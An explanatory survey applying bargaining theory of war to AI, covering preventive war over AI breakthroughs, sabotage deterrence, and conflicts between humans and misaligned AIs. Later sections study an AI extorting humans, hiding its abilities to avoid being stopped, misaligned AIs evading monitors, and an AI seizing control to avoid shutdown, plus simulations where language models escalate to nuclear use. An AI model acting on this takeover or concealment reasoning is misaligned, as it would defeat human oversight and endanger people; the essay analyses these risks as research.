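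They could try to settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but a weak country gains by pretending to be strong. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the mathematical theory, proves that this incentive to bluff can make some risk of war unavoidable. Suppose B may have made a secret breakthrough in AI. B would win a war 80% of the time with the breakthrough and 40% without it. A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B has it, and each side's losses from war would equal a tenth of the value of the prize.

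A could keep the peace by always giving B 0.7, which is what a strong B would get by fighting. But then a weak B would claim to be strong, and A would do better to fight than to give 0.7 every time. So B's claim is believable only if making it brings some risk of war. With these numbers, the paper's formula puts the risk of war at 10% or more however the two sides negotiate, even if both would keep any treaty they signed.

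Secrets about how much a country minds fighting are less of a problem than secrets about its strength. If both sides know how strong each is, they can divide the prize in proportion, and neither gains by attacking. But the most important secrets about AI concern strength. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show which algorithms run inside it or how capable an unreleased model is. A government also can't safely prove that its AI has found a way into a rival's computers, because the rival would then fix the flaw.

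### How a fast shift in power removes the deal

States can go to war even when neither is hiding anything from the other. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell argued that many wars come from commitment problems, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. The most relevant case for AI is a country about to become much stronger.

Suppose the two sides are again evenly matched, but A is building an advanced AI and will be stronger next year. The prize is worth 1 this year and 4 over all later years, and whoever wins a war keeps it from then on. If B attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.0.

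If B waits, A can offer it at most this year's whole prize, which is worth 1. B can still fight next year, but it will be less likely to win. A will be stronger by then and will have no reason to offer B more than B could get by fighting.

| A's chance of winning next year | Most that waiting is worth to B | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 + 0.45 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.44 | Wait |
| 69% | about 2.0 | Either |
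| 90% | 1 + 0.10 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.32 | Attack now |
| 100% | 1.0 | Attack now |

If A's chance rises only to 55%, the two countries can make a deal. If it rises to 90%, B attacks, even if A never planned to attack B. This can happen without either country misjudging the other and without the AI having goals of its own.

In the 90% case, A could try to prevent the attack by promising B a quarter of the prize in future years as well. B would then get 2.0 by waiting. Even after becoming stronger, A would prefer keeping this promise to fighting, because it would get 3.0 instead of 2.88. But A would get 0.68 more by breaking the promise and offering B only 8%, which is all B could then expect from a war. B therefore has no reason to believe the promise unless A would face a penalty of at least 0.68 for breaking it.

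The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance rises by ten points a year, from 50% to 90%, B never does better by attacking. In the first year, waiting is worth up to 2.28 and fighting is worth 2.0. This assumes that the future is always worth four times the present. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which also concluded that rational states can usually bargain their way through a gradual shift in power.

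Each year in this example stands for the time two governments need to renegotiate. If that takes a year, they have about ten chances to adjust during a ten-year takeoff, but a six-month takeoff may be over before they have agreed on anything. So a fast takeoff could cause an ordinary preventive war between states, even if it never gave anyone the power to rule the world.

A takeoff lasting a few days would leave the weaker state no time to attack. But a government that expected one might attack years earlier, while the AI was still a research project that could fail.

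### Would AI really change who wins?

Fearon himself doubts that AI will cause such a large shift between nuclear powers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He expects nuclear states to remain this safe even if their enemies have superintelligent AI.

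To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, or block nearly all of them. Fearon thinks AI can't make either plan reliable. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work correctly the first time, and nobody could test the plan. The defender could also take simple precautions, such as disconnecting its control systems from outside networks, building decoys or smuggling bombs into the attacker's country. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

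If nuclear weapons mean that war destroys 90% of the prize in the worked example instead of 20%, attacking now is worth only 0.25 to B. Waiting is worth up to 1, even if A is certain to win later. The calculation still understates the case for peace because it leaves out the people who would die.

But if B values the future more than 19 times as much as the present, B again does better to attack than to face certain defeat later. A leader who thinks the first country with superintelligence will rule the world forever might value the future that highly. Talk of permanent domination could therefore make war more likely, even if Fearon is right that no such domination is possible.

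Two other contributors to the collection also worry about what leaders will believe. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, points out that fear of a disarming attack could lead a state to strike even if such an attack was technically impossible. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that a crisis carries some danger, when each side fears the other will move first, but he thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely.

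AI could also help a country take territory that its enemy would not risk nuclear war to defend. One of Fearon's examples is China using AI to better target American bases during an attack on Taiwan. Such a war would look much like past ones, with an advantage for the side that first used AI well.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways a preventive war over AI might start. They judged war unlikely overall, but thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. One possible reason is that a state with a monopoly has better weapons and weaker opponents, while a state that is falling behind has to attack the leader.

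### The historical record

The best-known example of this kind of fear is Germany's before the First World War. Its leaders expected Russia to finish modernising its army and railways by 1917, after which Germany might be unable to win a war against Russia and France together. Some historians think this is why Germany was willing to fight in 1914.

Historians disagree about how much Russia's growth mattered in causing the First World War. Baliga and Sjöström mention Fritz Fischer, who argued that Germany wanted to expand, and Fred Iklé, who thought each power feared that if it waited, the enemy would strike a decisive blow. Iklé's explanation makes the war pre-emptive, meaning that a side starts it because it expects an attack very soon. If Germany mainly wanted more territory, we can learn little about AI from this case. But if Russia's growth was the reason, a few years' warning of a shift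 in power was enough to help start a world war.

Israel's attack on Osirak is a clearer case. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed this nuclear reactor near Baghdad because Israel feared Iraq would use it to build a bomb. No wider war followed. Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, then put far more effort into a secret weapons programme, but had not built a bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. An attack on a large AI data centre might likewise delay one project and lead the country to hide the next one.

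Osirak also fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about monopolies. Israel probably had the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East at the time and wanted to keep it that way.

Many large shifts in power have passed without war. The United States overtook Britain economically in the late 19th century, and Britain chose to settle its disputes with the Americans. The American nuclear monopoly ended without a preventive attack. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities, but let China test its first bomb. The United States considered bombing a North Korean reactor in 1994 but negotiated instead. China's economy grew from about an eighth the size of America's in 2000 to about 70% in 2020, and the two countries stayed at peace.

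We can't estimate the probability of war from these cases, partly because people remember wars better than wars that didn't happen. But the cases suggest that states prefer targets they can attack easily and with little risk of retaliation. Israel could destroy Osirak in one raid, and Iraq had no easy way to hit back. The United States and China can't attack each other as easily or safely. A country without nuclear weapons that tried to build a powerful AI would be in a position more like Iraq's.

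The peaceful cases are weaker evidence about a very fast takeoff, because Britain had decades to adjust to American power and Americans had years to get used to a nuclear-armed China. The worked example suggests that if AI changed the balance of power within months, deals that had kept the peace might no longer do so.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also damage a rival's AI project without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect major powers to threaten this, and they propose organising the threats into a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Every state would know this, which should deter them all from trying.

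The name MAIM comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival before the rival has built the weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how this sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to secretly corrupting a rival's models, and then to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Its description suggests that states may end up in this situation by default. They might act because they fear a rival's power or fear that the rival will lose control of its AI.

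In the worked example, B goes to war because it has no other way to stop A from becoming stronger. If B could easily delay A's project with a cyberattack, it would have much less reason to fight, which is the best argument for MAIM. That argument holds only while sabotage stays easy and the victim doesn't respond with something worse.

#### Can states see what their rivals are doing?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a state may not know when to act. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to track. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Work on superintelligence might also happen in many laboratories at once, which would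 make it harder to monitor.

False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are dangerous, and that spies flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. They would flag 18 dangerous projects and 98 ordinary ones, so about five alarms in six would be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit companies running chatbots or cloud services.

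More spying could reduce these mistakes, but it would create others. A spy who checks a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival has good reason to keep spies out and might spread false information to look less advanced.

#### What would count as crossing the line?

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states should threaten sabotage when a rival starts fully autonomous AI research, the strongest form of recursive self-improvement. David Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to stop it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most projections expect this to take months to years, and adds that inspections could help states enforce earlier limits.

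They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no enemy has yet shut down the American power grid. But an ambiguous limit is harder to apply to AI research. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas a laboratory can gradually hand over more of its research to AI with no visible event to mark the change.

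#### Would the threat work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that stops its AI project under threat of sabotage loses about as much as it would if it continued and a rival destroyed the project. It may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would force the state to spend money on defence, which would slow its research. They add that small attacks would warn it of larger ones, and that if it continued anyway, everyone would know it meant to dominate them. These points are reasonable, but they mostly show that sabotage could delay a determined state. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project.

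That increases the risk of escalation. AI Frontiers describes how each side might expect to be attacked by its rival if it appears close to superintelligence, and so conclude that it should attack first. Baliga and Sjöström show how this can happen even between governments that would both prefer peace. If a first strike gives a large enough advantage, a small chance that the other side is an aggressor can make a nervous government attack, which gives calmer governments a reason to attack as well.

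Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but argue that these dangers come from the race itself. Without an agreed system, a country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry and no other way to stop its rivals, might prefer a preventive war. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But if governments announced MAIM as a policy, an engineer's mistake that shut down a data centre could easily look like an attack.

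#### Faster or slower?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before advanced AI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten this period. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and states to take risks with safety and security.

In the bargaining model's terms, Kreps wants to reduce secrecy, but a faster race could worsen the commitment problem. Sharing more information without speeding up the race would avoid this trade-off, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same collection why that would be difficult. Civilian and military AI often look the same, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military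 AI recognisable, such as distinct hardware.

### How states compete in 2026

Governments compete over AI largely through trade rules. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Chinese companies have found ways around these restrictions. Kreps and colleagues cite a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that some companies flew suitcases full of hard drives abroad.

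China also has export controls. In August 2020 it added AI technologies such as personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which companies need a licence to sell abroad. This gave the Chinese government a say over any sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, while the United States was demanding one. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek still let anyone download many of their models.

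Export controls can slow a rival's growth without an attack, so they are a much less destructive way to prevent a shift in power than war. But they can also cause a shift in power. If American rules kept China far behind, Chinese leaders would have more reason to fear the future and less to lose by disrupting the supply of chips. Many of the best chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so AI could be one of several causes of a war there.

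Neither set of export controls is a preparation for sabotage or war. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that cyber forces already develop ways to attack rivals' data centres, since planning such attacks is their job, but they don't identify a particular plan. Their assumption is plausible, but states plan for many wars they never fight. Any preparations would be secret, so the lack of a public threat is only weak evidence that nobody is making them.

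### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

If the main danger is that rivals fear what the leading state will do, the leader could try to reassure them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that reassuring them would be in America's own interest if doing so prevented a war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

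The simplest approach is for the country to make a public promise, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. The difficulty, as for A in the worked example, is that the punishment for cheating has to be larger than the gain, and the gain from ruling the world could be enormous. Other states usually punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not need them.

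A promise can also fail because the people who made it leave office or change their minds. China might trust one American president but not the next. Patell and Guest add that nobody in government has ever had as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so rivals may reasonably wonder how it would change the people who held it.

They therefore also consider steps that would make an attack on other countries very difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. In the worked example, A would give up the ability to get a 90% chance of winning, so that B no longer had to trust it. The measures they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain abilities. Some of their more speculative ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

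A rival would also have to believe that the measures were real. Brundage suggests that inspectors could account for most of a country's computing power, since advanced chips are limited in number and speed. That would help, but a government could still worry about uncounted chips, or that a later government might remove the rules.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint to threats of sabotage, and wants states to become more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes how the United States could do this by protecting its AI industry from attack and preparing defences against other countries' AI weapons, instead of relying on being first. If the country could survive a rival getting advanced AI first, it would have less reason to use force to prevent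 that.

Private companies make it harder for states to reassure each other, because foreign governments may not distinguish the companies from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as evidence of American state power. But DeepMind was a London company owned by Google's parent. A promise from the White House might therefore do little to reassure China if an American company was openly trying to build superintelligence first.

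But Patell and Guest think even partial reassurance could be enough to keep a rival from starting a war. For example, suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then destroy China's independence. Together, these give a 10% chance of disaster. If American restraint cut the last figure to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%. The reassurance might also need to last only a few years, if the rival expected to catch up.

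## Would AIs and humans bargain or fight?

The theory of why states usually avoid war also applies to any parties that can hurt each other and make deals. A misaligned AI that wanted more computing power could attack the people who control it or offer to work for them. Some writers therefore expect AIs and humans to settle most of their conflicts peacefully. Others doubt that the two sides could trust each other, or that humans would gain much from peace with far more capable AIs.

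### The case for trade

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that the first misaligned AIs able to plan and act for themselves will be too weak to take over the world. They might try to escape or ask for legal rights. Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, thinks humans should seriously consider granting such rights, because AIs that could own property, sign contracts and go to court would have less reason to lie or fight.

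His example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole money to buy them, humans might catch it and switch it off, and it would never get another paperclip. If it could legally earn money, it could buy them without stealing. An AI without rights has more reason to hide what it wants, since its owners can retrain it or switch it off as soon as it reveals its goals.

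Barnett's *Quick takes* compares advanced AIs to genetically engineered humans, who might become much smarter than everyone else and still prefer working within existing institutions to overthrowing the government. They could prefer this without sharing anyone's values. Economists often model people as caring nothing about strangers, and these models don't predict that strangers will attack each other, because people usually do better by trading than by fighting.

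Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have the right to make contracts and own property. These rights would turn a single decision about whether to attack into a long series of trades, which an attack would end. Suppose an AI could seize property worth 100 but would then lose all its trade with humans. If trade brings it 10 a year, and it values each year's income at 95% of the previous year's, the trade is worth 200 in total and the AI does better to keep trading. If humans become less useful and trade brings only 2 a year, the total falls to 40 and the AI does better to seize the property. Salib and Goldstein therefore leave the most capable AIs, which might not need anything from humans, out of their argument.

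Humans would also have to keep their side of any bargain. Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to use AIs safely even if they are misaligned, suggested paying AIs while also using security measures to stop them from abusing their access. Barnett replied that an AI without property rights has no reason to believe it will ever be able to spend the money. He asked people to imagine that aliens had created them in a laboratory and promised to freeze them and pay them later if they admitted they had the wrong goals. Shlegeris agreed that legal rights would help, but thought they would reduce the risk without eliminating it, since governments sometimes seize the property of unpopular groups.

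### Extortion and dispossession

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed reply in the comments on Barnett's post. He argued that a capable AI will look for ways around any rule that stops it from getting what it wants, however much the rules allow. The paperclip AI gets more paperclips if it can own property than if it can't. But because AIs don't get sick, it might get even more if it could also start a pandemic without getting caught.

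Byrnes also pointed out that a peaceful settlement can amount to extortion. An AI that could start a pandemic might offer not to for a large payment. Both sides would prefer the payment to the pandemic, so it counts as a success in a bargaining model. The AI could repeat the threat five minutes later and ask for more. As AIs became stronger and humans had less to offer, the terms could get worse until humans were bargaining only for a painless death.

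Barnett thought AIs would lose interest in harming humans as they became more able to do it. A modern state could easily destroy hunter-gatherers, for example, but they hardly ever stand in anyone's way. He accepted that people often destroy wild animals' homes without meaning to, but saw three reasons why humans would do better. Humans can negotiate and sign contracts. They might upgrade their own minds. And AIs might protect weaker minds because they expect newer AIs to overtake them, much as young people support care for the elderly.

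The last reason depends on someone enforcing the rule. Byrnes argued that human societies can punish cheats because nearly everyone, including most police officers and judges, cares about behaving properly. If 99% of the population obeyed rules only when it benefited them, the people guarding the money and weapons would be as dangerous as everyone else. Barnett thought that people learn most of this behaviour from their culture, and that AIs in similar situations would learn it too. Another commenter observed that companies and states are also quite selfish, yet institutions still restrain many of them. Byrnes replied that humans run those institutions and need clean air and safe food themselves.

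In his most testable answer, Barnett accepted that AIs might extort humans, but thought humans would still be better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth that many people could retire comfortably.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, doubted that the retirement would last. He was replying to Barnett in an online discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024), which argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dai pointed out that humans living on their savings would consume a lot and produce little. Societies have often killed or dispossessed groups like this, including landlords after communist takeovers. Even without a war, humans could gradually lose their property through scams, blackmail and theft.

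The historical evidence for this is mixed. One commenter on the LessWrong post *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that this leaves out those who lost everything, such as the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty. Britain's great landowners lost their political power over about a century but many kept their estates, while Russia's lost their estates within months of the 1917 revolution. British landowners were not obviously more productive than Russian ones, but the British state kept enforcing their titles to the land. If AIs did most of the work of enforcing property rights, retired humans would depend on AIs as those landowners depended on the state.

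### Goldstein's three causes of war

Goldstein thinks that AIs and humans with conflicting goals would be unusually likely to fight, even if both acted rationally. They might disagree about who would win, expect the balance of power to change, or have no way to limit a war once it began.

#### Disagreement about who would win

AIs and humans have never fought a war, so neither side would have past battles to learn from. An AI's test scores don't show how likely it would be to win one. An AI can't catch a disease and might make decisions in billionths of a second, but it needs electricity. Even its developers understand little about how it chooses its plans.

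Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal, since both sides might be equally unsure. Goldstein expects their estimates to differ because AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently and many people will be overconfident. For example, someone who believes an AI can never be more than an obedient tool will see no need to bargain with it.

In Wei Dai's example, a group of AIs think they have a 99% chance of winning a war against humans, who think their own chance is 50%. If the war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, the AIs would demand at least 79% of it and the humans at least 40%, which adds up to more than 100%. They could make a deal only if they expected the war to destroy at least a third.

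#### Agreements that change the balance of power

Goldstein expects AIs to find it even harder than a rising state does to commit to today's terms, because they become more capable, sometimes suddenly, with more computing power and data, and might improve themselves.

He adds that some of the most important agreements would change who is stronger. AIs might want the right to improve themselves, but if humans allow a little self-improvement, they'll face a stronger opponent in the next negotiation. Humans might want an off switch, which would leave the AIs weaker in that negotiation. Two countries would have the same problem negotiating over a hill from which either could shell the other.

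#### Nothing to spare in return

Enemies often limit their wars. Goldstein relies on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that they do this using focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. Examples include a coastline, a national border, or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons.

In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore expects to gain from holding back only if it thinks its enemy is more than 50% likely to do the same.

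Human armies have reasons to expect restraint from each other, since each can spare enemy civilians in the hope that the enemy will do the same. AIs may have no civilians, cities or farmland for humans to spare. Any AI might be able to join the fighting, and humans might not be able to attack a data centre in a city without killing many people. Distance makes it harder for countries on different continents to conquer each other, but it might hardly matter in a conflict between humans and AIs.

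#### What might prevent a war

Goldstein suggests remedies for each cause. Better tests, research into how AIs reach decisions, and war games could help both sides estimate who would win. Humans could cap how fast AIs improve and stop them from improving themselves. They could also give each side something to protect, by keeping civilian and military AIs separate or by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published "price list", which would match each human city with a particular computing cluster.

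He also suggests more trade with AIs, and either citizenship in existing democracies or a democratic AI state, since democracies rarely fight each other.

Measuring AIs' abilities and limiting how fast they grow look like the most useful of these ideas, because they would help even if AIs had very strange goals. The price list would work only if AIs valued the clusters, and an AI that could quickly copy itself elsewhere might give up a cluster to destroy a city. Some of the other proposals work against each other. Goldstein wants AIs that think like humans, so that the two sides agree about the odds, but he also suggests building AIs that think very differently from one another, so that they find it harder to unite.

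Barnett's analysis covers only AIs of roughly human power. Suppose a stronger AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of what was at stake. Under the same bargaining model, peaceful deals would still be possible, but they would all leave humans with between 1% and 2% of the total. So even if Barnett is right that AIs would rather bargain than fight, the bargain could be terrible for humans.

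### Mohseni's model of peace on bad terms

The philosopher Aydin Mohseni tests Barnett's hope in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026). He compares what humans would get from a peaceful deal with what they had before AI, rather than with what they would get from a war. He borrows the term "mutualism" from biology to describe a relationship in which both sides do better than they would without each other.

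Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, meaning what it would have if bargaining failed. If AIs could outbid people for land and energy, or take those resources, humans might accept a deal that left them poorer than they were before AI.

In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed supply of resources, and five quantities determine the result:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
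| Independence | The fraction of its full output that the AI could still produce without human help |
| Alignment | How much weight the AI puts on human well-being compared with its own goal, from 0 to 1 |
| Cost of conflict for humans | The fraction of their pre-AI well-being that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| Cost of conflict for the AI | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output |
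| Bargaining power | How much of the gain from a deal the AI can take for itself, for example because it is more patient or acts faster |

#### How much leverage humans need

Suppose AI lets humans produce ten times as much from the same resources. Humans then need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them that tenth only if it would otherwise lose more than a tenth of its output, either because it depends on their help or because they could damage it.

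| AI's independence | Output it would lose without human help | Extra damage humans must be able to threaten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 85% | 15% | None |
| 95% | 5% | More than 5% of its full output |
| 100% | 0% | More than 10% of its full output |

An AI that becomes more capable but no more independent still relies on humans to the same degree. If its ability doubles, it can produce twice as much with or without human help. But greater ability does weaken humans' threats. If humans can destroy 20 units of output and the AI can produce 100, they can threaten a fifth of its output. If the AI later becomes able to produce 1,000, they can threaten only 2%, which is no longer enough to protect their one-tenth share.

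The table shows only when an acceptable deal exists, and the AI may be able to insist on a worse one. Suppose humans need 5% of all resources to be able to keep working for the AI. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, and humans would be even worse off without a deal, it will give them only this 5%. By Mohseni's formula for well-being, they would then be about 62% as well off as before AI, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. In another of his examples, humans need a third of all resources, and trade stops being good enough for them while the AI still needs them for about two-thirds of its output.

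Competition between AIs could raise the human share, but never above the value of what humans contribute. Competition between humans would lower it, because if an AI can get the same help from several groups, those groups undercut one another until each accepts no more than it would get without a deal. A small group that controlled all the advanced chips might therefore do well for a long time while most people did badly.

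#### How much alignment humans need

Once the AI no longer needs humans and they can't hurt it, they depend entirely on how much it cares about them. Mohseni proves that its alignment must then be at least

κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*)

Here κ is the AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it can achieve with all the resources. The share of resources that humans need is *x*, and *b* is their well-being before AI, which is about 0.63 in his units. The AI gives up κ*x* of its own goal to let humans keep their share, so a more capable AI has to care more about them to make the same gift. If humans need a tenth of the resources, the formula gives:

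| AI's capability | Alignment needed under any method of bargaining | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | at least 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | at least 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | at least 0.994 | 0.996 |

These figures depend on the units used to compare human well-being with the AI's goal, so nobody could check a real AI against them. The trend towards perfect alignment holds in any fixed units, but only if the AI's goal is insatiable, that is, if the value it gets from extra resources keeps growing compared with what humans get from them. If AI also made resources more useful to humans, so that capability and human productivity rose together from 10 to 1,000, the figure in the last column would stay at 0.73. An AI that wanted only a limited number of paperclips might also need much less alignment.

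#### The transition

Mohseni also argues that while humans can still stop AI from becoming more capable and independent, they will do so if they expect a worse deal later. This holds even when both sides could gain from continuing, because the AI can't credibly promise to share those gains.

A partly aligned AI can make this problem worse. In one of his examples, humans needlessly stop progress in 65% of cases if the AI doesn't care about them at all, and in 86% if its alignment is 0.8. The partly aligned AI gives them a better deal at first, so they have more to lose. Needless stops disappear only when alignment is close to 1.

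A policy of stopping any very capable AI would also give every such AI a reason to hide its ability, if it loses little by doing so and probably won't get caught. Even an AI that cared about humans might hide its ability to keep helping them. Mohseni concludes that concealment would not show that an AI was misaligned, and that tests could miss the abilities humans most needed to know about.

Alignment might not last either, if AIs that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned AIs leave a tenth of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 30% of the misaligned AIs and confiscate half their resources, a misaligned AI loses 15% on average, so it keeps less than an aligned one. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, the detection rate falls as misaligned AIs spread. Once a third of the population is misaligned, the average loss falls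 to 10%, the same share that aligned AIs give up, and beyond that point misaligned AIs take over.

#### The objections Mohseni answers

Many very unequal partners in nature get along. Mitochondria have lived inside other cells for over a billion years, and humans feed enormous numbers of farm animals. Mohseni replies that in such cases the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. When tractors and cars replaced horses and mules, the United States lost most of these animals. If humans survived as AIs' domesticated animals, that would not be the partnership people hope for.

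AI could also make the world so rich that supporting humans would take only a very small share of its resources. Mohseni agrees that humans would then need less alignment from AI, but points out that an AI that doesn't care about them would still have no reason to give up even that small share. People would always need some land, food and energy.

Barnett's comparison with hunter-gatherers suggests that AIs might simply leave humans alone. Mohseni accepts that failed bargaining would then leave humans as well off as before. But an AI could make humans poorer without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and energy. Barnett's comparison therefore works best as an objection if AIs want little that humans have.

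Hanson has argued that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law. If AIs enforce it, humans' protection depends on how much those AIs care about them. A rule built into every AI would work, but he counts this as a form of alignment. Many of today's laws protect people who have little power, because enough other people support those laws. Humans might benefit from such laws as long as AIs found them useful in dealing with one another, and Mohseni's two-sided model is of little use for analyzing this case.

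The largest gap is that he assumes AIs will become independent of humans and doesn't predict when. Human leverage might never disappear if people kept finding new work that AIs couldn't do, but it could disappear quickly if robots could build and run everything from mines to chip factories. Mohseni therefore advises watching how capable AIs are and how much they still need human workers, chips and power. He also wants binding agreements made while humans can still stop the transition. The legal rights Barnett proposes for AIs could be part of such an agreement, but humans would need guarantees in return.

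### Strike first or be switched off

Mohseni mostly studies deals, but an AI that expected humans to switch it off might not wait for one. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the choice between waiting and taking over. The AI earns a reward of 1 in each period it keeps running, but humans may switch it off for good in any period. It can also give up some reward once to take over, after which nobody can switch it off.

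Saklakov's main example is a patient AI that values each period at 99% of the one before. If it has a 1% chance per period of being switched off, staying under human control is worth about 50, and taking over is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses by doing so. It will take over if that loss is less than about 49.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The last column below instead gives the chance of success the AI would need for an attempt to be worthwhile, if failure left it with nothing and trying had no other downside.

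| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of staying under human control | Highest cost worth paying for a certain takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 9% |

Fear on one side makes an attack by the other more likely. If nervous humans raise the chance of a shutdown from 0.1% to 10%, an AI that would have needed near-certain success may attack at one-to-ten odds. Saklakov concludes that peace can't last if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, because humans who understand this will try to switch it off first and the AI will expect them to. An aligned AI has no incentive to attack, but only because Saklakov defines it as one that would suffer a huge loss from harming or disobeying humans.

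Whether the AI would attempt a takeover also depends on its patience. If it valued each period at only 90% of the one before, a 1% chance of shutdown would not make a takeover worthwhile, even if the takeover involved no losses.

Saklakov's model supports part of Barnett's argument. In the top row, where humans have given the AI a right not to be switched off, it has no reason to fight. But the model doesn't include deals, and the AI gains only safety from a takeover. A real AI might also want human property, which is why Yudkowsky put the value of a takeover so far above that of trade. Giving up the off switch would also be the kind of concession Goldstein warns about, since it would leave humans weaker in every later dispute.

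### How current models behave in conflicts

These models concern AIs with lasting goals of their own. Researchers can't yet test such an AI in a real conflict with humanity, but they have put existing AIs in simulated conflicts.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries and choose among actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up weapons and, in rare cases, used nuclear ones.

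Newer models have not been more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and no model surrendered. This fits Goldstein's worry that AIs might not recognise the limits that human armies do. But a model trained on novels and strategy games may treat a simulation, where nobody dies, as a story or a contest to win. The AIs were also playing national leaders, so the results are weak evidence of what they would do on their own behalf.

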